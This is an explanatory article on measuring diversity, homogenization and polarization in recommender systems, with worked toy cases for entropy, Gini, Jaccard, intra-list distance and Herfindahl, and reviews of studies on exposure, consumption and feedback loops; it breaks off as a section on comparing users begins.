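# Measuring diversity, homogenization and polarization in recommender systems

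## What recommenders produce and the levels at which it is measured

A recommender system is software that selects, from a large set of items, the few that each person will see. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) lists the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Online shops, film services and music apps also use recommenders, because they hold too many items for anyone to look through unaided.

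Critics accuse recommender systems of pushing everyone towards the same popular items, so that tastes converge. They also accuse them of a seemingly opposite effect, splitting the public into camps that see different things and come to think differently. Researchers test both claims by computing metrics from records of what a platform showed and what people chose. The result depends heavily on the metric, as an example with four invented users and two recommendations each can show.

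### From catalogue to list

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides a large platform's recommendation process into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick, shallow process then picks promising candidates from a pool that can contain billions of items. Ranking scores each candidate by the value of showing it to this user at this moment. Re-ranking then changes the order to serve other goals, such as avoiding consecutive posts from one account.

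Designers usually add variety at the re-ranking stage, which limits what it can achieve. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) point out in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* that reordering the candidates will not help if they all resemble one another.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, write the core of the process in one line. A function R(u, i, t) gives item i a score for user u at time t, and the user's list K consists of the k items with the highest scores:

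$$K_{u,t} = \text{top-}k_i \; R(u,i,t)$$

This formula has no term for what other users receive. The system builds each list separately, so the variety across all lists is a by-product unless the platform adds a rule about it.

### Exposure, consumption and preference

Exposure is what the system shows a user. Consumption is what the user then clicks, plays or buys. Preference is what the user likes or would ask for, and platforms mostly have to guess it from consumption.

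The gap between exposure and consumption can be large. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The largest news category took 37% of the recommendations and 69% of the clicks, so the app would look much narrower in an audit of clicks alone than in an audit of recommendations alone. Most clicks also came from outside the recommendation lists. Where the app had logged a list for the same day, only 11.3% of clicks fell on an article in that list, and headline modules accounted for 65% of all clicks that Park could match to an article. The recommendation logs are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because they record that the app generated a list but not whether the user scrolled to it.

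The roles of ranking and user choice vary by platform. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) covers 208 million US users during the 2020 election. It compares all the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds, the news they saw after ranking, and the news they engaged with. Ideological segregation, the degree to which liberals and conservatives get separate news, rose with ranking and again with engagement. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) compares the links that Google Search showed people with the links they selected. People selected more partisan news than they were shown. A measure based on clicks alone therefore can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of user choice.

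What people consume is also an unreliable measure of what they prefer. For example, people reply to posts that annoy them, and engagement-based ranking treats the replies as interest. Economists distinguish revealed preference, which they infer from what people do, from stated preference, which people report. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for 806 Twitter users. The study collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. The Stanford HAI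 article *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar result for 715 users of X, formerly Twitter. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them.

Users may also have no settled preference to find. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) starts from the observation that people often learn what they value only by trying it. Someone who has never heard jazz has no opinion of it, and a system that never plays them jazz will collect no evidence that they might like it.

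### The feedback loop

Recommendations shape choices, and those choices train the next recommendations, in what researchers call a feedback loop. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulate this loop using about one million purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. At each step, a simulated shopper buys from the recommended list with a fixed probability. Otherwise the shopper buys from a personal candidate set of 40% bestsellers, 40% products from the shopper's own history and 20% products new to the shopper. At the end of each period, the program retrains the recommender on all purchases so far, including those prompted by recommendations. After a few rounds, an item's popularity is partly a result of earlier recommendations, so sales figures are no longer independent evidence of what people wanted. The size of this effect in the simulation depends on the assumed shopping rule, which is the weak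 point of any such simulation.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that shows part of the loop in real users. The experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed before, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. For people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made almost no difference to whom they followed. The chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so the algorithm's earlier influence on whom they followed still affected what they saw.

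### Levels of measurement and what people fear at each

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 studies and found that researchers name outcomes inconsistently. Specifying whose data go into the calculation clears up much of the confusion.

The smallest unit of measurement is a single recommendation list. Analysts check whether its items resemble one another, mostly because a repetitive list, such as five near-identical videos in a row, may bore the user.

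Diversity is also measured for one user over time, because a varied list can be the same every day. The main concern here is the filter bubble, a term the activist Eli Pariser coined around 2010 for a personalized stream of information that narrows to what a person already believes. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) tests for it by running news recommenders through repeated rounds. With most of them, the number of topics fell and users' clicks grew more repetitive. Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2019) had no user data for *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems*, so they simulated viewers who moved from film to film on IMDb, Netflix and Google Play, sometimes following a recommendation and sometimes jumping to a random film. The variety of genres rose quickly as viewers followed fewer recommendations, then levelled off.

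Pairwise measures compare how much two users' items overlap. Comparing many pairs gives a measure of homogenization, which means users becoming more alike in what they are shown, consume or prefer. A claim about homogenization has to specify which pairs were compared, since results can differ for pairs of friends, strangers or people with similar tastes.

The next level is a user and their neighbours, who may be friends, followed accounts or the users with the most similar tastes. The concern at this level is the echo chamber, in which people hear their own views back from those around them. Unlike a filter bubble, which can form around someone with no contacts, an echo chamber requires other people. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) notes that researchers use the two terms interchangeably, adopts one term for both, and describes the empirical research as inconclusive.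 Some of the disagreement may arise because studies measure different things under one name. Pappalardo and colleagues classify echo chambers as systemic outcomes because the phrase describes a group, even though many tests for them start from individual users.

At the level of the whole population, three separate fears tend to run together:

- Everyone consumes the same hits. The evidence is mixed. Bengani and colleagues cite an audit of Google News in Germany in which eleven outlets supplied 86% of the articles over six days. On the other side, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved plays from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones.
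- Monoculture, in the stricter sense, means that many deciders rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out the worry that an option which the one algorithm passes over has no second chance, but also argues that a monoculture can in theory produce any result, given the right algorithm. A single recommender can hand four people four entirely different lists.
- Polarization means the population separating into distant groups. Pappalardo and colleagues count at least twelve definitions in the literature, so a claim about polarization says little until it comes with a formula.

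A shift in opinion is also distinct from polarization. In the X experiment, switching to the algorithmic feed moved answers on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on affective polarization, which Gauthier and colleagues calculated from how warmly people rated Democrats and Republicans.

A local measure is an average of values computed for each user, or for each user and their neighbours. A global measure is computed from the pooled output, or from all users at once. Individual diversity is a local measure of how varied each user's recommendations or consumption are. Collective diversity is a global measure of how evenly and widely the pooled recommendations or consumption spread over the catalogue. Individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli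 and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations with retail and music data.

### Four small cases

A hypothetical service has four users and eight items: two news stories (N1, N2), two sports clips (S1, S2), two songs (M1, M2) and two films (F1, F2). Each user gets a list of two items.

| Case | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate interests | N1, N2 | S1, S2 | M1, M2 | F1, F2 |
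| B: same hits | N1, S1 | N1, S1 | N1, S1 | N1, S1 |
| C: two camps | N1, S1 | N1, S1 | M1, F1 | M1, F1 |
| D: ring of overlaps | N1, S1 | S1, M1 | M1, F1 | F1, N1 |

In Case A, each user gets a speciality and no two users share an item. In Case B, all users get the same two items. In Case C, the users form two pairs; both users in a pair get the same items, and the two pairs have no items in common. In Case D, each user shares one item with the next, and the last user shares one with the first.

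**Shannon entropy** measures how evenly things spread over categories. If $p_c$ is the share of items in category c, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when everything falls in one category and highest when all categories have equal shares, which for four categories gives 2 bits. In Case A each user has a single category, so the average entropy per user is 0. In the other three cases each user's recommendations are split evenly between two categories, so the average is 1 bit. Across all eight recommendations, Cases A, C and D each have two in every category, so the pooled entropy is 2 bits. Case B has four news and four sport recommendations, so its pooled entropy is 1 bit.

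Published entropy values often use a different scale. Park divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories that occur, so 1 means a perfectly even distribution across those categories. This gives 0.835 for the news app's pooled recommendations and 0.540 for the clicks. Case B would score 1 on this scale, the same as Case C, because the count excludes music and film, which nobody receives.

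Consumption entropy also depends on sample size. A user who clicks once has an entropy of 0, however varied the list was. To correct for this, Park repeatedly drew from each user's recommendations only as many items as the user had clicked. The average gap per user between recommendation entropy and click entropy was 0.288 before the correction. After it, the gap was 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. Much of the raw gap therefore came from users having fewer clicks than recommendations. Another measure still showed some narrowing. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the largest category's share was 6.9 percentage points higher in clicks than in the matched recommendations.

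**The Gini coefficient**, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequally recommendations or purchases fall on items. With $x_i$ as the count for item i, n as the number of items and $\bar{x}$ as the average count,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item has the same count and approaches 1 when one item out of many receives every recommendation, so a high Gini means low collective diversity. Case A gives every item one recommendation, so its Gini is 0. In Case B, two items have 4 recommendations each and six have none. Each of the two differs by 4 from each of the six, which makes 12 pairs with a difference of 4. The double sum counts every pair in both orders, so it is 2 × 12 × 4 = 96. The denominator is 2 × 64 × 1 = 128, so the Gini is 0.75. In Cases C and D, four items have two recommendations each and four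 have none, so the Gini is 64/128 = 0.5.

The sum has to include the items with zero recommendations. Without them, Case B would have counts of 4 and 4 and a Gini of 0, the same as Case A. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues include the whole catalogue in their collective Gini, but their individual Gini covers only the items a person has bought. The individual Gini is therefore 0 both for a shopper who buys one product fifty times and for a shopper who buys fifty products once each.

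**The Jaccard index** measures the overlap between two sets, as the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Four users make six pairs. No pair overlaps in Case A, so the mean is 0. Every pair is identical in Case B, so the mean is 1. In Case C, two pairs are identical and four have nothing in common, so the mean is 2/6, or 0.33. In Case D, the four pairs of adjacent users each share one of three distinct items, giving 1/3 each, and the two opposite pairs share none, so the mean is 0.22.

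The index can compare any two sets. Park used it to compare the news categories that people had selected as interests with the three they clicked most. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when Park shuffled the stated interests among users, so stated interests predicted clicks slightly better than chance.

The four results together:

| Case | Average category entropy per user (bits) | Pooled category entropy (bits) | Item Gini | Mean Jaccard, all pairs |
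|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate interests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: same hits | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C: two camps | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| D: ring of overlaps | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The measures rank the cases differently. Average entropy per user makes Case A the least diverse and does not separate the other three. Pooled entropy makes Case B the least diverse and gives Cases A, C and D the same value. Case A is the most even by the Gini coefficient. Only the Jaccard index distinguishes the two camps from the ring, but no pair of users in Case C has a similarity equal to the reported 0.33.

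## Measuring the diversity of one person's list and of the whole system

Every user in Cases B, C and D has a category entropy of 1 bit. Other measures computed on one list at a time could not distinguish these cases much better, because each user gets two items from two different categories. Researchers can choose from several single-list measures, which can rank the same lists in opposite orders.

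### Intra-list distance

Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, started from a complaint about Amazon. A customer who had bought several books by Hermann Hesse could get a top five made up entirely of Hesse. Each suggestion was accurate, but the list was poor. To measure this, the study added up the similarity of every pair of items in a list. Researchers now often report the opposite quantity, intra-list distance, as an average over the pairs. For a list L of n items, with d(i, j) as the distance between items i and j,

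$$\text{ILD}(L) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

Suppose d is 0 for two items of the same category and 1 otherwise. Each list in Case A then scores 0, and each list in Cases B, C and D scores 1. A longer list of N1, N2, S1 and M1 has six pairs, and only the pair of news stories shares a category, so its intra-list distance is 5/6, or 0.83.

The 2005 formula for intra-list similarity sums the similarities of all pairs of items, so it grows with the length of the list. If every pair has a similarity of 0.2, a list of five items (10 pairs) scores 2 and a list of ten items (45 pairs) scores 9. The average is 0.2 for both. Since similarities normally don't exceed 1, a published intra-list similarity above 1 suggests that it was calculated as a sum rather than an average.

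Choosing the distance d between two items is harder. *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* (2024) lists several options from the literature, including the overlap between the items' genre labels, the words in their descriptions, their distance in a product taxonomy (a tree of categories and subcategories) and users' ratings of them. Changing d can reverse which of two lists ranks as more diverse. For example, one list might contain a football match report, a football podcast and a football documentary, and another might contain documentaries about football, whales and bread. If d compares topics, the football list scores 0 and the documentary list scores 1, and if d compares formats, the scores are reversed.

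Labels also distort similarity scores in unintended ways. Ziegler and colleagues used Amazon's book taxonomy, which had 13,525 topics. Parts of it grouped authors alphabetically, so two science-fiction writers whose surnames began with the same letter scored as more similar than two whose surnames began with different letters. The researchers judged the effect small because these branches sit deep in the tree.

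The choice of d makes a large difference on real data. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, computed six diversity measures on top-ten lists for 1,000 randomly chosen users, using film and book ratings. Five were intra-list distances that differed only in d. For films, the genre-based distance had a correlation of 0.4 with the tag-based distance. The distance based on a trained recommender's internal description of each film had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with all the others. The "intra-list distances" reported in two papers can therefore be nearly uncorrelated, even for the same lists.

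Averaging over pairs causes a different problem, because it can score a list with two near-copies of each extreme above a list spread evenly across the range. For example, four news articles could be placed on a political scale from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). If two articles are at 0 and two at 1, four of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and two have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.67. If the articles are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the average is only 0.56.

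Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show the same effect in two dimensions. Sixteen points in a square of side 1 have the highest possible average distance, 0.91, when four are stacked on each corner. The same points average 0.71 when spread over a regular grid.

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, tested whether this happens with real items. They compared intra-list distance with dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items in the list. For each measure, they built sets of up to 128 items by repeatedly adding the item that raised that measure most. On MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with distances based on genre, the sets built for intra-list distance contained films with identical genres and reached on average only 15% of the dispersion of the sets built for dispersion. The sets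 built for dispersion reached 96% of the intra-list distance of the sets built for intra-list distance.

Randomly chosen films reached 88%, so a recommender can score near the top of this scale without being designed to diversify, and a high score alone is weak evidence.

Dispersion isn't a good replacement for intra-list distance in measuring diversity, because it drops to 0 as soon as two items in a list have the same genres, which happens in almost any long list. Ohsaka and Togashi conclude that intra-list distance suits neither evaluation nor optimization, and that dispersion suits optimization better than measurement. Intra-list distance is still in use, however. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for testing recommenders, includes it as one of the most prominent diversity measures in the literature.

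### Which properties common measures lack

Mironov and Prokhorenkova turned complaints of this kind into three axioms that any diversity measure should satisfy. Monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever some distances between items grow and none shrink. Uniqueness requires the score to rise when an item not already in the list replaces a duplicate. Continuity requires small changes in the distances to cause only small changes in the score. None of the fourteen existing measures they checked satisfies all three axioms.

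| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between pairs (intra-list distance) | yes | no | yes |
| Smallest distance between pairs (dispersion) | no | no | yes |
| Share of distinct items | no | yes | no |
| Vendi Score | no | no | yes |

The four news articles show how intra-list distance violates uniqueness. If two articles are at 0 and two are at 1, replacing one of the articles at 0 with a centrist one at 0.5 gives the list three different positions instead of two, but lowers its score from 0.67 to 0.58. Dispersion violates monotonicity because a single duplicate keeps it at 0, however far apart the other items move.

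The Vendi Score, a newer measure, converts all the pairwise similarities between items into something like a number of distinct ones. In one of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, three points lie on a circle. When one of them moves further from the other two, the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916, although the points have become less alike.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, so the axioms don't contradict one another. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, so in practice the computing time can grow very rapidly with the number of items. Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest that such measures might still be usable for a set of about 100 items, but they did not test this.

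How much these failures matter depends on the purpose. Real lists rarely contain the same item twice, but they often contain near-copies, such as one agency story from three outlets, and a continuous measure scores these almost the same as exact copies. An editor who wants readers to see both ends of a political dispute might still prefer the list that intra-list distance favours. The axioms apply only to lists of equal length, so they cannot be used to compare a list of five items with a list of ten. According to Ohsaka and Togashi, Gollapudi and Sharma proved that no measure can satisfy all of a different set of axioms they had proposed.

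### Counts, entropy and the Gini coefficient for one user

Some measures need only counts, not distances. The simplest is the number of distinct items. It is uninformative for a single recommendation list, because a list of ten items contains ten distinct items, but it becomes useful over time. A user who gets ten recommendations a day for thirty days receives between 10 and 300 distinct items, and a number near 10 means that the list hardly changed. If we count the items a user consumes instead, the number depends heavily on activity, since someone who plays 500 songs a month will usually play more distinct songs than someone who plays 20.

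Entropy has the same weakness if the analyst computes it over items. In a list of L distinct items, each has a share of 1/L, so

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{1}{L}\log_2\frac{1}{L} = \log_2 L$$

whatever the items are. Ten clips of the same football team and ten clips on ten subjects both score 3.32 bits. A researcher who reports that item-level entropy stayed constant across recommenders has only confirmed that all the lists had the same length.

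Entropy over categories avoids this, but the result depends on how fine the categories are. For example, a list of eight videos might have four about football, two about tennis and two about cooking.

| Categories | Entropy (bits) | Entropy divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, food | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Football, tennis, cooking | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Four football leagues, tennis, cooking | 2.50 | 0.97 |
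| Every video its own category | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The third row assumes that each football clip comes from a different league. Splitting a category can never lower the entropy, so a platform with a detailed taxonomy looks more diverse than one with a coarse one, even if they show the same videos. Dividing by the maximum, as Park did for the news app, reduces this difference in the example but does not remove it.

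The choice of categories can also change which of two lists measures as more diverse. One list might have four football clips from four leagues, and another might have two football clips from one league and two pasta recipes. If the categories are sport and food, the football list has an entropy of 0 bits and the mixed list has 1 bit. If the categories are leagues and dishes, the football list has 2 bits and the mixed list still has 1. An analyst should therefore fix the categories before looking at the results, and use the same ones for every system and period compared.

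Entropy also doesn't measure how different the categories are from each other. A list that is half politics and half economics has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a list that is half politics and half cookery. Intra-list distance can distinguish these lists if d is smaller for related subjects.

The Gini coefficient is the riskiest of the count-based measures for a single user. When it covers only the items a person has consumed, as in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, it can put two people in the wrong order. Suppose one listener plays two songs five times each. The counts are equal, so the Gini coefficient is 0, which looks like perfect diversity. Another listener plays ten songs, one of them 11 times and the other nine once each. The mean count is 2. The popular song differs by 10 from each of the nine others, so the double sum is 2 × 9 × 10 = 180, and

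$$G = \frac{180}{2 \times 10^2 \times 2} = 0.45$$

By this measure, the listener with ten songs has less diverse taste. The coefficient measures only how evenly plays are spread across the songs in the calculation, and someone who listens to only a few songs can still play them about equally often.

Including the songs that each person never played ranks the two listeners correctly. With a catalogue of 1,000 songs, the listener with two songs has a Gini of 0.998 and the listener with ten has 0.9945. But almost every listener then scores very close to 1, which makes the differences hard to read. Entropy over plays works better here, giving 1 bit for the listener with two songs and 2.42 bits for the listener with ten. Reporting the number of distinct songs beside any individual Gini would also reveal the problem.

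### How diverse people think a list is

A diversity formula can behave sensibly and still not match the diversity users perceive. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach tested this in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, which reports four studies with films and recipes. They built seven-item lists with low, middle and high intra-list similarity and asked crowdworkers to rate each list's diversity from 1 to 5. Of the 791 people who finished, 531 passed the attention checks.

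Two of the studies computed similarity from latent vectors, which are rows of numbers that a recommender learns for each item from users' ratings. The other two used item descriptions, namely genres for the films and ingredients plus cooking directions for the recipes. The table gives the average rating for diversity.

| Items | Basis of similarity | Participants | Low-similarity list | High-similarity list | Significant difference |
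|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Latent vectors | 223 | 4.05 | 3.17 | yes |
| Films | Genres | 55 | 4.09 | 3.82 | no |
| Recipes | Latent vectors | 195 | 4.31 | 4.22 | no |
| Recipes | Ingredients and directions | 58 | 4.02 | 3.46 | yes |

The method that worked for films failed for recipes, while the method based on descriptions worked for recipes and failed for films. The failure of genres is odd, because participants mentioned genre more often than anything else when they explained how they had judged the films. With only 55 people, the study may have missed a modest effect. Each condition also used a single list, chosen from ten candidates, so a rating may reflect those particular films. The evidence that a measure needs checking in each domain is stronger than the evidence for any particular measure.

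Even with latent vectors for films, where the measure worked, people did not distinguish the low-similarity list (4.05) from the middle one (4.12). Changing the order of the same seven items also made no significant difference, which supports using intra-list distance, since its formula has no term for position. However, Jesse and colleagues note that an earlier study, with twelve-item lists and more extreme mixtures, found signs that order matters. *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?* (Slokom, 2024) mentions a variant, expected intra-list diversity, that accounts for ranking.

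Dokoupil and colleagues used personalized lists instead of fixed ones. Their 216 valid participants picked films or books they liked, and a program used those choices to build lists of eight recommendations, weighing predicted relevance against one of three diversity measures. With a 10% weight on diversity, 101 people chose the list built with genres as the most diverse, 72 chose the one built with plot summaries, and 43 chose the one built with other users' ratings.

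In another task, participants put lists with different diversity weights in order. They agreed with the program on 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 70% when one list had a weight of at most 0.1 and the other at least 0.9, but 50% when both weights were between 0.25 and 0.75. People notice large changes in measured diversity more reliably than moderate ones, so users may not notice a small but statistically significant gain in a metric.

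The same study compared participants' judgments with seven predictors: the six diversity measures and the predicted irrelevance of the list. When all seven agreed on which of two lists was more diverse, participants still said the opposite in 28% of cases. Irrelevance alone matched their judgments 61% of the time, as often as the best diversity measure did. A list of things a person does not want can apparently look varied. A third of participants also said beforehand that diverse recommendations differ from what they have already consumed. Measures of a single list cannot capture that because they don't use the user's history.

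The survey by Ziegler and colleagues suggests that readers' perception of diversity levels off as lists become more diverse. The 2,125 participants, members of the book-sharing site BookCrossing, each judged one list of ten books. When the lists came from a method that recommends books similar to those a reader already likes, readers thought the lists covered more of their interests as the weight on diversity rose to about 0.3. Above that weight, their answers hardly changed, although the measured similarity of the books in each list kept falling. Satisfaction with these lists peaked at a weight of about 0.4. For lists from a method that recommends what similar readers like, diversification had no significant effect on satisfaction.

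### Coverage and aggregate diversity

Collective diversity needs its own measures because good scores for individual lists do not guarantee variety across the whole system. In *Integrating Individual and Aggregate Diversity in Top-N Recommendation*, Çanakoğlu, Muter and Aytekin (2021) found that focusing on any two of accuracy, individual diversity and collective diversity left the third unsatisfactory.

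Catalogue coverage is the number of distinct items that appear in at least one user's list, divided by the number of items in the catalogue. It is 1 in Case A, 0.25 in Case B and 0.5 in Cases C and D. Ziegler and colleagues instead use "coverage" to mean the share of items for which a system can make a prediction. A system can have full coverage in that sense while recommending the same ten items to everyone.

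Adomavicius and Kwon defined aggregate diversity in 2012 as the number of distinct items across all users' lists. It is 8 in Case A, 2 in Case B and 4 in Cases C and D. Other researchers use the name for system-wide measures in general. Ferrari Dacrema, for example, counts coverage, entropy, the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index as aggregate diversity metrics in *Demonstrating the Equivalence of List Based and Aggregate Metrics*, so a reader has to check which formula a paper uses.

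Neither coverage nor the plain count depends on how often the system shows each item, so an item that reaches one user counts as much as an item that reaches a million. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists this as a theoretical limitation of coverage, called quantity-insensitivity. Much of the recent criticism of collective measures appears in research on item fairness, which uses the same formulas to study whether items get equal exposure.

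### How evenly the system shares out exposure

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, does take quantities into account. If $s_i$ is item i's share of all recommendations, then

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of each item's share of all recommendations. It equals the probability that two recommendations, drawn at random with replacement from everything the system showed, are the same item. In Case A it is 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125, in Case B 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, and in Cases C and D 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of items, which is how many equally popular items would produce the same value. This is 8 in Case A, 2 in Case B and 4 in Cases C and D. Ferrari Dacrema defines the index as 1 minus the sum of squares, so a high value in that version means high diversity. Ferrari Dacrema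 also proves that the index determines the average distance between users' lists, which connects it to measures of how alike users are.

Three invented systems show how the collective measures differ. Each system recommends ten items from a catalogue of 100 to each of its 1,000 users, so it makes 10,000 recommendations.

| System | Coverage | Gini over the whole catalogue | Herfindahl index | Item entropy (bits) |
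|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: each item appears 100 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 6.64 |
| Nine hits in every list, and the last slot rotates through the other 91 items | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.090 | 3.97 |
| The same ten hits in every list | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.100 | 3.32 |

Coverage gives the nine-hit system the same score as the perfectly even one, although nine items take 90% of the exposure in the nine-hit system. The Herfindahl index barely distinguishes the nine-hit system from the ten-hit one, even though 90 items get no exposure in the ten-hit system, because the index squares each item's share. In the nine-hit system, each of the 91 rotating items has a share of about 0.001, so together they add about 0.0001 to the index. Ferrari Dacrema notes that a quadratic measure has low sensitivity to items with few recommendations. A researcher who worries about a few dominant items can use the Herfindahl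 index, but one who worries about obscure authors or sellers should also measure coverage.

The Gini values in the table count items with no exposure. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, also include such items, but some studies leave them out. A short formula connects the two versions. If c is the catalogue coverage and $G_{shown}$ is the Gini coefficient over the items with at least one recommendation, the coefficient over the whole catalogue is

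$$G_{all} = 1 - c\,(1 - G_{shown})$$

For Case B, with c = 0.25 and $G_{shown}$ = 0, the formula gives 0.75, the value in the first section's table. Readers can use it to convert a published figure if the paper also reports coverage.

The two versions can move in opposite directions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations from a catalogue of 100 items and at first shows ten items 100 times each. Then $G_{shown}$ is 0 and $G_{all}$ is 0.90. The platform then moves 10% of the exposure to 20 items it had not shown before, so that the original ten appear 90 times each and the other 20 appear 5 times each. $G_{shown}$ rises to 0.57, as if the system had become less equal, while $G_{all}$ falls to 0.87 because it covers the whole catalogue and 20 more items are now shown.

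Data that omit the rarest items raise a similar difficulty. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2018), in *The reinforcing influence of recommendations on global diversification*, illustrate the Gini coefficient with American first names from 1880 to 2009 and find that it fell, meaning that parents' choices became more even. Their data hold only the top 1,000 boy and girl names for each year, so the result does not cover children with rarer names.

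### The effect of list length, number of users and catalogue size

All the collective measures depend on the number of recommendation slots, which is the number of users multiplied by the length of the list. With 1,000 users and ten slots each, a system can show at most 10,000 different items. If the catalogue holds 100,000 items, coverage cannot exceed 0.10 and the Gini coefficient over the whole catalogue cannot fall below 0.90. The system reaches both limits when no item appears twice, so a Gini coefficient of 0.90, which would normally suggest extreme inequality, is the most even result possible here.

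The number of users affects coverage and the Gini coefficient even when there are, in principle, enough slots to show every item. If each user gets ten items at random from a catalogue of 1,000, which favours no item over any other, the expected coverage is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, with 50 users and 99% with 500. The Gini coefficient falls from about 0.67 to about 0.25 because chance differences between items even out as the counts grow. Longer lists have a similar effect: with 50 users and 20 items each, coverage rises to 64%. A pilot with a few hundred users will therefore tend to show lower coverage and a higher Gini than the full service, even if the algorithm is the same.

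Catalogue size alone can change coverage and the Gini coefficient. If the service in Case B adds eight new items and shows them to nobody, coverage falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The Herfindahl index stays at 0.5, because items without exposure add nothing to a sum of squared shares. A rise in the Gini coefficient between two dates may therefore mean only that the catalogue grew faster than the audience.

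The worst possible score also depends on the length of the lists. Since a list normally does not repeat an item, recommendations are most concentrated when everyone gets the same k items. Each item then has a share of 1/k, so the Herfindahl index cannot exceed 1/k. The value of 0.100 for the system with ten hits is therefore the maximum for lists of ten, although it would be low on a scale that ran up to 1.

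Rampisela and colleagues deal with this by rescaling. They compute the score of the fairest and the most unfair recommendations that are possible for the given numbers of users, slots and items, and stretch the scale so that these become its two ends. For the Gini coefficient,

$$G_{rescaled} = \frac{G - G_{min}}{G_{max} - G_{min}}$$

In the three-system example, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 0.90, so the ten-hit system scores 1, the worst possible, and the nine-hit system scores 0.90. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) makes a similar adjustment when the catalogue has more items than there are slots, by counting only as many items as the slots can hold.

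Rescaling makes a score easier to read but does not remove the differences that chance produces in a small sample. In the random example with 50 users, the lowest possible Gini is 0.5, because the 500 slots could show 500 different items once each, and the highest is 0.99. The random lists, at 0.67, still score about 0.35 after rescaling, although the system favours no item. To remove the effect of chance as well, an analyst can draw equal numbers of users from the systems being compared, keep the list length and catalogue the same, and also score random lists of the same size.

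## Measuring how alike users have become

Cases C and D have the same coverage, Gini coefficient and Herfindahl index, although Case C splits the four users into two camps and Case D joins them in a ring. These measures count only how many times each item appears, not who received it. Homogenization means that users become more alike, so testing for it requires comparing users with one another.

An analyst has to decide what to compare, which pairs of users to compare, and how much similarity to expect as a baseline. Studies differ on all three, and changing one decision can reverse the result.

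### What to compare

Recommendation lists show what users were exposed to. Most are short and the same length, so they are the easiest records to compare. Consumption histories show what users did with that exposure, but they vary widely in length. A history that goes back to a user's first day also changes slowly, because last week's plays are a small part of five years of plays. A preference vector describes a user's tastes with one number for each topic or for each hidden dimension that a recommender has learned.

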